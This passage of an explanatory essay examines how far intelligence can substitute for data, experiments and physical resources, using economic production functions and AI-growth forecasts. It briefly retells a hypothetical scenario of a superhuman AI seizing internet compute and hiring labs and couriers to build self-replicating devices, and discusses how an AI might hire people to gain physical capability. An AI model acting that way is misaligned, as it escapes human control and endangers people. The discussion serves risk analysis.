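# How far intelligence, data, experiments and physical resources can replace one another

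## The four inputs to reaching a goal

Reaching a practical goal takes some mix of intelligence, existing data, new experiments and physical resources. Economists call such things inputs and use a number, the elasticity of substitution, to measure how easily one can replace another. This has become important in forecasts about artificial intelligence because AI systems have the four inputs in very unequal amounts.

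Repairing a water pump can use all four inputs. Suppose a farm's electric pump still runs but delivers half the water it used to. The mechanic uses intelligence to list possible causes, such as a worn impeller (the spinning wheel that drives the water) or a blockage in the pipe. Data from the maintenance log makes wear less likely, because someone fitted a new impeller last spring. The manual gives the pressure that a healthy pump reaches with its outlet shut. As an experiment, the mechanic closes the outlet valve for a few seconds and reads the gauge. The pressure matches the manual, so the pump is sound and something is blocking the flow. The mechanic then uses physical resources, opening the housing of the intake strainer with a spanner and pulling out the weeds by hand.

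The mechanic could have used a different mix of inputs. A smarter mechanic might have guessed that the strainer was blocked from the season and the sound of the motor, and skipped the test. A less intelligent one with a full store of parts could have replaced the impeller, then the motor, then each length of pipe until water came. A log showing the same blockage in each of the last three Junes would have made the reasoning unnecessary. In every case, someone would still have had to remove the weeds.

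### Definitions and two hard cases

How much intelligence can replace depends on where one draws the lines between the inputs, so they need exact definitions.

| Input | Definition | What more of it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The ability to draw correct conclusions and make good plans from given information | A better diagnosis from the same log, manual and gauge |
| Data | Observations already recorded, whoever made them and for whatever purpose | A longer or more relevant log |
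| Experimentation | Changing something on purpose and recording the result, which yields data that did not exist before | More tests in a week, or tests on more pumps |
| Physical resources | Matter, energy, machines, sites and human hands | Spare parts, a van, a second mechanic |

Taking a new reading from the gauge without changing anything requires a gauge to be there and adds to the data, but it is not an experiment.

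A computer simulation of the pump counts as thinking, even though someone changes a setting and records what happens, because it works out the consequences of rules and measurements that its programmers put in. It can expose a consequence that nobody had noticed, but it cannot reveal a fact that the rules leave out, such as the weeds. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that simulations run faster than the things they represent only because they omit something, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He grants that simplified simulations help to pick out promising paths. When the thing under study is itself a program, running it can be a real experiment. A trial training run of a small AI model is one, because the run is an example of what the researcher is studying. In AI research, the computing power for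 such runs (experimental compute) has the same role as laboratory experiments in other fields.

Now suppose the farmer cannot use a spanner and telephones a mechanic. The hands, van and tools are the mechanic's physical resources, but the farmer still has the physical capability to get the strainer cleared. Physical capability is the power to get matter moved or changed, whether with one's own machines or through other people and their equipment. The farmer's capability depends on money, a working telephone and a mechanic who agrees to come, understands the request and does the job properly. An estimate of an AI system's physical capability should therefore include the robots it controls and the workers it could get to do a job properly, but not every worker it could write to.

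### Two definitions of intelligence

Intelligence is the hardest of the four inputs to define. Two definitions from AI research are especially useful because they give different meanings to the question of whether intelligence reduces the need for data.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out from well-known definitions of human intelligence and distilled a single sentence from them. Intelligence, according to Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still lists theirs among the definitions it compares. In the formal version an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards in any one environment can never add up to more than 1. An agent π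 then scores

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ of this kind that a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores badly on this scale because it earns high reward in one environment of small weight and little anywhere else.

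The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that measures of skill hide how a system came by the skill. Given enough recorded situations from a video game, a program can win by looking up the nearest match, with almost no power to handle anything new. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

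skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning, excluding anything it has already absorbed. Generalization difficulty measures how far the final test requires behaviour beyond what was good enough in training. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill on the same task, the first after experience of 0.4 and the second after 0.9. If the numerator is 1 for both, the first scores 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 2 and the second scores 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 1. Chollet offers this measure as a working tool and does not claim that it is the "one true" definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is a manifestation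 of intelligence.

Chollet defines intelligence so that a more intelligent system needs less experience to acquire the same skill. It remains open how high the ratio of skill to experience can go, and whether the available data contain what a particular goal requires. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, whether intelligence reduces the need for data is an empirical question. Their score doesn't account for what an agent knew beforehand, so an agent may score well because it learns fast or because its makers gave it a great deal of data before the test.

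The contrast is partial. Legg and Hutter point out that their measure also reflects how quickly an agent learns from past data, because a slow learner misses reward while it is still learning. Data efficiency is therefore only one of the things that raise the score.

In the formal version of their definition, the environment determines what each action does and what reward follows, so a person's bulldozer belongs to the environment. The informal phrase "ability to achieve goals" could be read loosely to mean that a person with a bulldozer is more intelligent than the same person without one, which would make physical resources part of intelligence by definition.

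The definition in the table avoids both problems because it measures how good the conclusions are when the information is held fixed. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say "Yes". Unknown to the player, "Yes" in the thirteenth round gets them shot, and a less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "No" and live. No amount of intelligence could have revealed the gun from the first twelve rounds, but more data could have, such as a warning from an earlier player's widow.

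The weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that training produces, are the hardest case to classify. Chollet calls a network trained to play one game a "skill program", an output of intelligence, and places the intelligence in the process that produced the network. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent, since it contains so much knowledge, and conclude that knowledge is not enough without something that can use it effectively.

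Large general-purpose models combine data and intelligence. When such a model reproduces the fact that strainers clog in early summer, it draws on observations that somebody once recorded, so that part is data. When it combines this fact with tonight's gauge reading to identify the fault in a pump absent from its training, it reaches a conclusion, and that part is intelligence. The weights hold both, and nobody has a clean way to separate them. It therefore helps to say which data one means. A model that solves a problem "without data" has usually done it without *new* data, while still relying on the enormous amount of data used to train it.

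### Quality, speed and copies

Intelligence, as defined above, means only the quality of thought. Speed and number of copies are separate quantities, though people often lump all three together as "more intelligence". A mechanic who thinks twice as fast comes up with the same possible causes in half the time. A hundred identical mechanics can work on a hundred pumps at once, or divide up a long manual. A better mechanic thinks to check the strainer when the other hundred would not.

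Neither Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence nor Chollet's includes computing resources. In Legg and Hutter's, the agent and environment take turns, and the time each turn takes is not measured. They argue against adding limits on computing resources, noting that we would not call a rat with human-level learning and problem solving more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Chollet lists computation, time and energy as further kinds of efficiency that could be added to his definition. In 2026 posts quoted in Noah Smith's economics newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, and lists processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall among the advantages that machines will have *besides* intelligence. Smith adds that AI agents can be copied, so an economy can expand cognitive work by investing in more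 data centres to run more agents in parallel.

Quality, speed and copies have different limits. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the day a cell takes to divide. More copies help when the work can be split up, but do little when they are all waiting for the same result. Speed and copies can sometimes substitute for quality, since, as Legg and Hutter observe, trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually work without much intelligence. This works well when checking an attempt takes almost no time or resources, but poorly when each attempt uses up equipment such as a pump.

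Quality may not be a single quantity either. Kelly denies that intelligence has one dimension. He notes that squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human can match, and that zoologists have no scale that ranks a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus. Chollet also ties intelligence to a range of tasks. It is safest to read "more intelligent" as "better at reasoning about the tasks in question".

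### The dispute over "thinkism"

Kelly takes the sceptical position in his 2017 essay, writing that "Intelligences are only one factor in progress." *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, is named after the belief he rejects, that only a shortage of thinking power holds progress back. He argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because it doesn't contain all the facts. The rest have to come from experiments. Their results contradict one another, so researchers have to run more, and experiments on living things take days, months or years however fast anyone thinks. Particle physics also needs huge equipment. Kelly writes that even if the best physicists were a thousand times smarter, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new."

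Kelly's 2008 essay quotes a scenario in which an AI smarter than any human absorbs the internet's spare computing power and works out within hours how to design artificial proteins. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced devices. Kelly attributes such scenarios to "a confusion between intelligence and work".

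That is a little unfair to the scenario, which does include physical work. The AI pays for laboratories to synthesise materials, a courier to transport them and somebody to mix them. But everything works at the first attempt, with no test between the design and the finished device, and a defender of the scenario has to justify that premise. The defender would argue that a good enough thinker can extract from existing data much of what others need experiments to find, and needs so little physical help that it can hire it.

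Kelly sounds more certain than his argument justifies. He makes a good case that some goals require some experiments, but he doesn't estimate how many a much better thinker would need, and he expects AI to accelerate discovery significantly. His line about the collider is also too strong, since old data can contain results that nobody has extracted yet. He recently reposted *The Singularity Is Always Near*, twenty years after writing it, with a note in which he still calls a technological singularity (a sudden runaway of machine-driven progress) "an ongoing illusion."

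Others have since debated the same question in different terms. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes about factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, and Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, treats intelligence as one factor of production among many. Smith notes that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, while long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. He quotes Clifford Sosin, who argues that intelligence is limited by contact with reality, because a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts." The trucking figure is weak evidence by itself, since law, cost and habit also keep drivers in work. Smith also cites another writer, Ruxandra Teslo, who blames frictions of this kind for AI's slow economic effect.

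The difference between goals that need only thought and goals that need physical work matters to forecasters because an AI system can have a great deal of intelligence, run fast and in many copies, and hold much of the written record in its weights, while running only on machines that belong to somebody else. To estimate how much harm such a system could do, a forecaster has to decide how much its lack of physical resources matters. If intelligence is a poor replacement for tests and physical work, that lack is a strong safeguard, and the things to watch are robots, laboratories and who has access to them. If the system can use intelligence to replace most of the tests and can hire people to do the rest of the work, an email account and some money may be enough to begin. The answer can also differ from goal to goal, since one person can clear a strainer in ten minutes, while finding a new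 particle may take a collider.

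## What it means for one input to replace another

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a rule that turns amounts of input into an amount of output. A common choice for studying replacement is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES. For intelligence I and physical input P it is

Y = [a·I^ρ + (1 − a)·P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, such as the number of pumps a workshop repairs in a week, relative to today's number. P covers hands, tools, parts and vans. I is the amount of useful thinking that goes into the repairs, combining quality, speed and number of copies. A thousandfold increase in speed or copies has a definite meaning, but quality of thought has no agreed unit. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much thinking counts relative to physical input. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other, and σ (sigma),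 the elasticity of substitution, expresses the same thing on a more convenient scale.

The formula is a kind of average. It raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and then raises the result to the power 1/ρ so that doubling both inputs doubles the output. When ρ = 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, the smaller input counts for more, and as ρ approaches minus infinity, the output comes to depend only on the smaller input.

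Suppose a is 1/2 and both inputs start at 1, so Y is 1 for any σ. Then suppose I rises to 1,000.

| σ | ρ | Case | Y if P stays at 1 | P needed for Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | Fixed proportions | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | Complements | about 2 | about 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb-Douglas | about 32 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Substitutes | about 266 | 0 |
| ∞ | 1 | Perfect substitutes | about 500 | 0 |

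With fixed proportions, output equals the smaller input, as when each van needs one driver and there are 1,000 drivers but only one van. Cobb-Douglas is the borderline between complements and substitutes. The exponent 1/ρ is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches 0 the formula approaches I^a × P^(1−a). Here that is the square root of I × P, or about 32. With perfect substitutes, a unit of thinking does the same job as a unit of physical input, and output is the average of 1,000 and 1, or 500.5.

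### How little physical input is enough

The fourth column of the table shows how much a surge of intelligence would raise output, which is what economists usually ask. Someone worried about a particular harmful outcome needs the last column, which shows how little physical input would still be enough to cause it.

At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/I + 0.5/P). The term 0.5/I shrinks towards zero as I grows, but keeping Y at 1 still takes a P of at least 0.5, half the original physical input. At σ = 1, raising I to 1,000 lets P fall to 0.001 with Y still at 1, but P can never reach zero. At σ = 2 the workshop needs no physical input once I reaches 4, since (½ × √4)² = 1.

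Complementarity between two inputs is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Every σ below 1 implies a ceiling on output and a floor under P, but the floor can be very low. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512 and the floor is about 0.002. The floor also depends on the weight a. At σ = 0.5 it is 1 − a, so a goal with nine tenths of the weight on thinking requires only a tenth of the original physical input.

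The elasticity σ also determines how the cheapest mix of inputs changes when their relative prices change. If the price of thinking halves relative to that of physical input, the cheapest way to keep output the same is to multiply the ratio of I to P by 2^σ, which is about 1.4 at σ = 0.5, 2 at σ = 1 and 4 at σ = 2. When σ is below 1, the share of the budget spent on thinking falls, because the buyer doesn't buy enough extra thinking to offset its lower price.

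Economists can therefore look for evidence about σ in accounting data. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, point out that a computer chip now has 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. Yet the share of income in the US private business sector that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below 1 predicts such a fall, but the share rose for a while in the late 1990s, so the fit is imperfect.

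### Amdahl's law

An elasticity of 0.5 describes a job whose stages follow one another. Suppose a repair takes one hour of diagnosis and then one hour of work with a spanner. A mechanic who diagnoses a thousand times faster needs 3.6 seconds for the first stage, so the repair takes just over an hour instead of two, and the workshop's output about doubles, as in the table. If diagnosis takes no time, the spanner work can run at half speed, but no slower, and still finish within the original two hours, which gives the floor of 0.5.

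Computer scientists know this relation as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original running time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Amdahl's law is the CES formula with ρ = −1, where a is the share p, I is the speed s, and P is the speed of the rest, which stays at 1. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) also treats Amdahl's law as this case, and takes a value of ρ close to −1 as typical of scientific fields.

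Amdahl's original paper (1967) contains no equations. He was arguing against the idea that many parallel processors would soon outdo a single fast one. He reported that about 40 percent of the instructions a computer executed were for managing data, and this "housekeeping" seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought designers of a special-purpose machine might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. He concluded that parallel processing could raise throughput by at most five to seven times. Halving 40 percent leaves 20 percent, which gives a limit of 1/0.2, or 5, the lower end of his range.

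Amdahl's ceiling depends on how the job divides into parts. Amdahl himself remarked that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, even though nobody could easily foresee how. According to a caption in the 2007 reprint of his paper, the law assumes a problem of fixed size. On larger problems the sequential part can become a negligible share of the work, and large numbers of processors are then very efficient. People with plenty of one input can choose goals that suit it, but this doesn't help someone who needs a particular result.

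The order of work also affects whether one input can replace another. If one mechanic diagnoses the next pump while a colleague repairs the last one, the slower of the two limits weekly output. The inputs are then needed in fixed proportions, although the tasks and the people are the same as before.

### When one failed step spoils the whole

A botched step can make the rest of a job worthless, whereas a slow one delays it. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because it was launched at a temperature that made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a production function around such cases. Each of n tasks has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the average share of the product's full value that remains after the task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins the product one time in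 twenty, or one who always takes 5 percent off its value. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together.

Small flaws compound quickly under this rule. If each of twenty steps has a q of 0.95, the result is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent of full value. If nineteen steps are perfect and the last has a q of 0.5, the result is 50 percent.

The O-ring function resembles Cobb-Douglas because both multiply their inputs. In Cobb-Douglas, a big enough gain in one input can offset any loss in another that leaves it above zero. The O-ring function limits such gains because no step's q can rise above 1. A planner who raises the planning step from 0.95 to 1 increases the value of the whole by about 5 percent, and any further skill at planning adds nothing. The planner can still help by teaching the person who does the weakest step, but only if instruction can improve that step.

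Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain of tasks, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one in a restaurant. But he lets a firm repeat the whole process as many times as it likes, and repetition can make up for poor quality. A group whose twenty-step process works 36 percent of the time has about an 89 percent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. However, the group needs materials for all five attempts, and it must still be able to try again after a failure.

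Checking work along the way reduces how much is wasted when a step fails. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. Kremer shows that the most skilled workers should do the later stages of such a process, because a mistake there destroys more finished work.

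Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the gain from automating the next, so a forecaster who assesses the tasks one at a time will get the total gain wrong.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, because damage to one link can do great harm. This holds for the target of an attack, but the attacker's plan is also a chain of steps and can fail at any of them.

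### Substitution, efficiency and a change of route

Suppose the workshop's accounts show that each repair takes half as much van time as last year. One possible reason is that the office spends longer planning the rounds, so that one trip serves two farms. The steps of the job are the same, but extra planning has replaced some of the driving. This is substitution in the strict sense, and σ measures how far one input can replace the other.

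The workshop might instead have bought a van that is twice as fast, which halves van time without any extra thinking. Economists represent such a gain in efficiency by replacing P in the formula with B × P, where B rises as each unit of physical input does more. The effect can be large even though σ stays the same. At σ = 0.5, the floor of 0.5 applies to B × P, so a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the minimum P to 0.05. A very intelligent system might find such gains, so a floor calculated from today's methods may not be permanent. Once a better method is published, less intelligent people can use it too.

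The workshop might also have stopped driving out to clear blocked strainers and talked farmers through the job by telephone instead. This would be a different route, meaning a different sequence of steps to the same goal. The job would no longer need the van, but the farmer would need a spanner and the ability to use it. The workshop's books would show a fall in physical input, although part of that input would have moved to the farm.

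Switching routes can make inputs look like good substitutes even when they can't replace each other on any single route. Suppose one route to a goal needs 1 unit of thinking (I) and 1 unit of physical input (P), and another needs 10 units of thinking and 0.1 of physical input. Both have fixed proportions, so extra thinking saves no physical input on either route. Someone with I = 1 has to take the route that needs P = 1. Once I reaches 10, the other route opens and P can fall to 0.1. An observer who sees only the totals will find that a tenfold increase in thinking replaced nine tenths of the physical input, which is the pattern expected if σ were 1, although σ is 0 on both routes.

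Economists have formalised this idea. In *A new class of production functions*, a firm picks a single technique, described by a "local" production function, and then produces with it. In an earlier paper, Charles Jones proposed a production function in which σ is very low in the short run but rises to 1 in the long run. Growiec (2006) showed that the long-run value of exactly 1 depends on assuming that how much a new technique does for labour is independent of how much it does for capital (machines and buildings). Without that assumption, the limits on substitution within each technique still affect the long-run result, so substitution may become easier over time, but no theorem guarantees by how much.

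How far one input can replace another depends on the time allowed, because somebody has to discover a new method, build the equipment for it and learn to use it. Farmers have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti model this as a fixed list of tasks with new procedures for carrying them out. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.3 between tasks. The studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. They regard such figures as an upper limit on σ between tasks, because firms can also shift tasks from workers to machines. None of these numbers is an elasticity between intelligence and physical inputs. Labour includes manual work as well as thought, and capital includes computers as well as tractors.

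Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects to the fixed list of tasks. Bayesian Investor expects annual economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest scenario that Charles Jones considers, and attributes the gap largely to different beliefs about how general AI's abilities will be. The objection has some force. New procedures can change how a farm plants seed, but a factory that brews protein from microbes plants none, so a model with a fixed list of farm tasks cannot include it. The factory still needs tanks, power and people to build it, however. Showing that AI avoids the weak links requires naming a route without them, and for many physical goals nobody has done so.

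The available routes to a particular goal matter more than the economy's average elasticity of substitution, especially when someone who wants to do harm can choose the route that requires the least of what they lack.

### Estimates outside their range

Researchers estimate σ from the amounts of input used in the past. The disputed forecasts concern amounts far outside that range, and a formula with a constant σ assumes that one input can replace another just as easily at those amounts.

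Suppose every repair takes two hours of unavoidable work, plus time wasted replacing parts that were not faulty. The wasted time is eight hours divided by I, so a mechanic with I = 1 needs ten hours and one with I = 2 needs six. An analyst with data on only these two mechanics could fit it exactly with a Cobb-Douglas curve in which each doubling of I cuts the hours by 40 percent. At I = 1,000, about ten doublings, the curve predicts a repair in under four minutes, but the repair would actually take two hours and half a minute.

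*Comment on Barnett (2025)* makes a similar objection to a forecast of economic growth. If remote work substitutes very easily for on-site work, a large increase in remote work could raise total output enormously. But an elasticity measured today for such broad categories cannot establish whether a bottleneck will appear later, because all the substitution so far may have been in the parts that are easy to replace.

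A study can also understate how far one input can replace another. In the example with two routes, anyone who studied only cases with I between 1 and 9 would conclude that thinking never replaces physical input, because they would miss the route that opens at 10. The result also depends on what a study counts. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) measured research inputs at AI companies in two ways and found a σ of 2.58 with one and about zero with the other.

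Computing is an unusually good test because computing power has already grown by a factor of millions, and its falling share of income suggests that it remained a complement to other inputs. This is evidence against expecting abundant, cheap thinking to replace everything else, but it is limited because those computers did only part of the thinking. As Charles Jones observes, a computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI system that made those decisions well would remove a bottleneck that existed throughout the period economists have measured, although it would still need to get the physical work done.

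## What extra intelligence gains when the other inputs stay fixed

In October 2024 Dario Amodei proposed a question for forecasting what very capable AI will achieve: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He was asking about the marginal return to intelligence, or how much more someone achieves when intelligence rises a little and everything else stays the same. Economists have since estimated this return for research in general and for AI research in particular. The estimates for AI research are so uncertain that they support opposite forecasts.

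### Amodei's five limiting factors

Amodei's essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five factors that can limit even a very intelligent system. Two of them, the speed of the outside world and the need for data, are also Kelly's objections to thinkism. The third is that some systems are too complex to predict reliably. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring today's state grows until the forecast is useless, so even a far better forecaster can predict only slightly further ahead. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, approval procedures and people's refusal to take part. The fifth is physical laws, such as the limit on the speed of any signal, which apply equally at every level of intelligence.

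Only the physical laws on the list are absolute. He expects intelligence to eventually work around many of the other limits, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, but such methods take time to develop.

One objection is that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" assumes minds whose quality of thought stays close to that of the best humans, even though millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Someone who expects AI to out-reason a Nobel laureate as easily as a laureate out-reasons a child could say that he hasn't addressed what such a mind could do. It might need one experiment where the geniuses need fifty, or find a fact in old records that nobody suspected was there.

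The objection is strongest against the need for data and the speed of the outside world, because a better thinker may need fewer observations and fewer rounds of waiting. It is weaker against human constraints, though a better persuader might get more people to cooperate. It has little force against chaos and none against the speed of light. Nobody has such a mind to test, so any estimate of how far it could loosen the softer limits is a guess. Amodei's list therefore can't set a fixed limit on what intelligence can achieve, but the objection doesn't show that the limit is high.

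### A model with numbers

Benjamin Jones opens his September 2025 paper with Amodei's question and builds a model to answer it. He considers a laboratory or company with a fixed research budget that wants to improve something measurable, such as survival with a particular heart disease. The research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. "Machines" here means microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI.

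The laboratory uses a machine for a task only if a dollar spent on the machine yields more than a dollar spent on wages. It then divides its budget among the tasks to progress as fast as possible. The rate of progress is a CES average of the outputs of all the tasks. Its exponent θ (theta) sets the strength of bottlenecks, as ρ does in the formula for two inputs.

In this model, how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and θ.

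If machines become 1 percent more productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by s percent, where s is the machines' share of the research budget. Jones takes s to be about a third, because labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD figures. The gain from each further 1 percent shrinks as machines improve, because the laboratory then needs to spend less of its budget on them.

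For large improvements, suppose machines become λ (lambda) times as productive at their current tasks. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

[1 − s × (1 − λ^(−b))]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which makes b equal to 1/2. With s = 1/3, machines that are ten times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast. Machines that are a hundred times as productive make it 2.04 times as fast, which is most of the way to the limit of 2.25 times for unlimited productivity.

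The figure of 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5 times each. At θ = −1, the machine tasks account for a third of what holds progress back and a third of the budget. Making them instantaneous therefore makes the work 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. It also frees a third of the budget, which the laboratory can spend on the human tasks, raising their output to 1.5 times its previous level.

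Even this overstates what AI can do, because much of the machine budget pays for things AI can't replace, such as buildings, materials and telescopes. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, only a sixth of the budget is affected. Each of the two gains is then a factor of 1.2, so progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

A gain of 1.44 times would still matter a great deal. If productivity growth rose by about that factor, from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be roughly 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times.

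### Why the share of tasks matters more

Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Let h be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. If machines are infinitely productive at everything else, Jones's formula for the speed-up becomes [h × (1 − s)]^(−1/b). The table shows the speed-up when s is one third. The middle column uses Jones's preferred θ, and the columns on either side apply his formula to stronger and weaker bottlenecks.

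| Human tasks that AI takes over | θ = −∞ (σ = 0) | θ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | θ = −1/2 (σ = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |

Jones uses a tenfold speed-up as the threshold for "transformative" AI because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of about 10 to 20. At θ = −1, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI takes over more than about half of the human tasks. Just past that point, the machines have to be almost infinitely productive. With 60 percent of tasks automated, machine productivity has to rise about a hundredfold, and with 80 percent, about tenfold. A country of geniuses that could do less than half of the human work would therefore not produce a tenfold speed-up, however many geniuses it had.

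But automation has little value if the machines are no better than people. Suppose machines do half of all tasks today, still with a third of the budget, and then take over the other half without becoming more productive. Jones's model gives a speed-up of 2.25 times. If the machines were only just worth using to begin with, full automation would give no speed-up.

The figure of 225 also assumes that every machine, including the telescopes, becomes productive without limit. Jones warns that such multiples are further out of reach if ordinary equipment remains a bottleneck. In his formulas, the ceiling at θ = −1 is 1 divided by the square of the share of today's spending that goes on tasks AI can't improve. If half of the machine budget goes on equipment AI can't improve, that equipment makes up a sixth of all spending. The ceiling with 90 percent of human tasks automated then falls from 225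 to about 18, and automating every human task raises it only to 36. In a field with a lot of expensive equipment, the equipment soon limits the gains more than the last few human researchers do.

These multiples all describe the initial speed-up. The longer-run gain is smaller where each advance makes the next one harder to find, as Jones expects for economic growth and computer chips.

Jones's machine productivity also differs from intelligence because it measures output per machine at a given task, which combines quality, speed and the number of copies. Better thinking could also enable a machine to do new tasks, which counts as automation in the model. The line between "smarter" and "does more tasks" is therefore less sharp than the results suggest. For example, an AI system that becomes intelligent enough to choose good research questions is both smarter and able to do more tasks.

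### Where the estimate of θ comes from

The ceiling in the table depends heavily on θ. With 90 percent of human tasks automated, moving θ from −1 to −1/2 raises the ceiling from 225 to 3,375.

Jones's main evidence is *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a production function of this kind separately to each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimated θ was below zero in every field and near −1 in the median field.

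That study measured how output changed with the people who took part, not with the machines. Jones notes this in a footnote and says that the same principles apply. They may, but applying them to machines requires two further assumptions. The first is that machine tasks combine with human tasks in the way that different people's contributions combine. The second is that the same θ holds when one input becomes thousands of times better, which is a much larger difference than that between colleagues.

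Jones also argues from evidence about machines. Telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers improve on the human senses almost without limit, but progress in the fields that use them hasn't exploded. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, radically improved an important part of drug design without speeding up the whole process very much. If θ were 0 or above, a large enough improvement in one task would have raised overall progress without limit. These examples are good evidence that θ is below zero, though they can't distinguish −1 from −1/2. Each of these machines does a narrow range of tasks, so the examples don't show how many tasks AI will eventually do.

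The economist Bronwyn Hall, in a published discussion of the paper, sees a problem with using the share of tasks. Computing transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the research tasks there. New tools can create new work for people. A laboratory might automate half of today's tasks and find that people still do half of the tasks on the new list. Forecasts that start from a fixed list would then overstate the gain.

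### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They borrow the term "effector" from robotics and neuroscience for anything that physically changes the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful. Once no waste is left, output has reached the effectors' physical limit and more intelligence adds nothing. They call this intelligence saturation.

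In one of their examples, AI could improve a school's teaching materials, but a teacher still has to use them with a class. They also note that a cook needs a recipe, but they know of no recipe that dramatically increases how much people enjoy food. They count any work that somebody has to do in person as physical, even if it takes a lot of thought, so surgery belongs to the physical sector along with bricklaying.

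Kording and Marinescu's model combines physical output and intelligence output through a CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.6. Any σ below 1 produces saturation, so the model shows how saturation would affect wages and output, but it is not evidence that saturation occurs. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this σ directly. They take 0.6 from the middle of the range of estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing, because they consider capital more like the physical input and labour more like intelligence. The match is loose because labour and capital each contain some of both.

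Even if an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 were right, the gain before saturation would also depend on the weights of the intelligence and physical sectors. If the two sectors have equal weight and start out equal, unlimited intelligence raises output to about 2.8 times its starting level. If the physical sector has a weight of only 0.3, output rises to about 6 times its starting level. Kording and Marinescu chose their weights for illustration, because economists find such weights hard to calibrate.

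They also review evidence for diminishing returns to intelligence:

- People in the top 3 percent of earners have slightly lower cognitive ability than those just below them.
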